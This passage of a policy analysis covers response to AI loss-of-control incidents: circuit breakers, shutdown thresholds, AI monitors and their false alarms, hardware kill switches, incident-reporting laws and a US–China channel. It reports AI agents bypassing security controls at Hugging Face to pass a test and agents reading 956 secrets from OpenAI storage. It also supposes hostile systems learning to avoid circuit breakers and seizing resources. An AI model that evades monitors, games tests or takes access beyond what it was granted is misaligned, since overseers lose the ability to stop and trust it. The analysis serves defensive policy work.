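Gruetzemacher does not explain how officials could tell an accident from an adversary, and he lists this among the framework's limitations. Mistaking either one for the other could be dangerous. If officials treat a hostile system as an accident, they may reset a circuit breaker within minutes and let the system continue. The system may also learn what triggered the breaker and avoid triggering it next time.

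If officials treat an accident as an attack, the shutdown may cause most of the harm. Suppose thousands of AI agents manage a country's food deliveries and begin outbidding each other for the same lorries. A short pause and a limit on their bids would solve the problem. But if officials suspect sabotage, they may keep the agents off for weeks while they search for a culprit, and shops may run out of food.

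Real incidents may not fit either category well. Gruetzemacher himself describes accidents in which systems coordinate in ways that look hostile, although none has a hostile strategy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deliberately bypassed security controls, but mostly to pass a test.

An automatic pause can still be useful when the cause is unknown, as long as nobody assumes that the pause shows what the cause was. Deciding when to restart is harder. Suppose officials think there is a 90 per cent chance that an incident is an accident. Restarting after an hour does 1 unit of harm if they are right and 1,000 if they are wrong, an average of about 101. Keeping the system off for a week does 50 units of harm either way, so they should wait. If a mistaken restart would do only 100 units of harm, the average for restarting falls to about 11, and restarting is better.

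Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful, for instance by stockpiling food and medicine for emergencies. Leaders might then be less afraid to order a shutdown. He hopes that a more credible threat of shutdown would also deter hostile AI systems, but this depends on their goals. He acknowledges that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

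### Deciding that an emergency has begun

Gruetzemacher largely leaves out how people detect and confirm an incident. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give these steps much more attention in another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies had not agreed on a consistent approach. Experts also disagreed about which warning signs mattered most.

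Without agreed thresholds, even a good escalation ladder may be of little use, because nobody knows when to take the first step. Delay is especially dangerous if a system is gaining access to more computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has taken control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They add that detection depends mainly on pre-release tests and the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor.

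Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear procedures for responding to serious warnings and practise them regularly. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who report dangers. Most of these recommendations concern referral upward, discussed in earlier sections, so they complement Gruetzemacher's ladder of stronger measures. They would also have addressed a weakness at OpenAI, where the people leading the response in July 2026 did not know about a warning sign that other staff had seen.

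### Automatic shutdown at AI companies

OpenAI wants to avoid some of these delays by taking people out of the decision. Scribner reports that the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, staff have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity.

Agents can do a lot in half an hour. On 19 July 2026, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage in the five and a half hours between an alert and the first attempt to stop them, an average of almost 90 every half hour. An automatic shutdown could have stopped them sooner if the monitor had recognised the problem and the shutdown had reached every agent involved.

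Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown, which would be no more reliable than the monitor that triggers it. Its monitoring can delay risky actions and alert people when it detects suspicious behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors missed many simulated attacks. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

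False alarms are also a serious problem because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one of them dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. The monitor will still raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The company could pause one session after each alarm, but it could not shut down all its agents 100 times a day.

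A sensible compromise is to automate small stops that staff can easily reverse, and to require stronger evidence or a person's approval for larger ones. An agent that could do severe damage within seconds would still need narrow permissions.

Automatic shutdowns can also do damage when the alarm is real. Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers disconnect a system by default if the breaker malfunctions. That is a good rule for an agent that writes software, but disconnecting an agent that controls the cooling in a chemical plant could cause an accident. The plant would need a simpler controller, or trained staff, ready to take over.

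Some proposals would build a way to stop AI systems into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would cut off an AI system's computing power even if the system ignored every command. According to Scribner, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank said engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The authorisation system would also create a new risk of accidents, because a fault in it could switch off chips that hospitals or power companies were using safely.

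### Legal duties

Lawmakers have begun to include loss of control in rules for AI developers. Apollo Research noted in 2025 that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice both mention it. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers incident reporting, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

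A duty to report can help warn other companies and help officials recognise a pattern, but it does not ensure that anyone can stop a system. The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state, because a badly designed stop can do harm. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply in stages from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

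American experts have had low expectations of further legislation. In January and February 2025, 24 of them assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts answered before California passed SB 53 and before the attack on Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

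### A channel between the United States and China

Any national law would have limited effect on agents that had spread to other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria that officials would apply in sequence to decide when an incident needs an international response. They would have to decide early enough for countries to help each other contain the system.

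Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that governments would probably respond too slowly to an AI crisis if they had to improvise everything. It recommends preparing diplomatic tools for particular situations, so that governments can act without first negotiating a comprehensive treaty. It also calls for channels between technical experts and policymakers, who would otherwise have to judge an unfamiliar threat with little help.

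China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025, a Chinese technical committee issued a guide to handling security emergencies at generative AI services, after publishing a draft in December 2024.

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants wanted China's cooperation against the rogue agents and thought a back channel should exist before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If it works, either government could use it to warn the other about escaped agents, or to explain that a sudden network shutdown is not preparation for an attack.

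The other side would still have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered a cyberattack would also have good reason to blame uncontrolled AI agents. Shared technical evidence could make an honest explanation more convincing, as when OpenAI matched its agents' stolen credentials to those in Hugging Face's investigation. But providing such evidence might require governments to reveal details of their own networks, which they may be reluctant to share with a rival.
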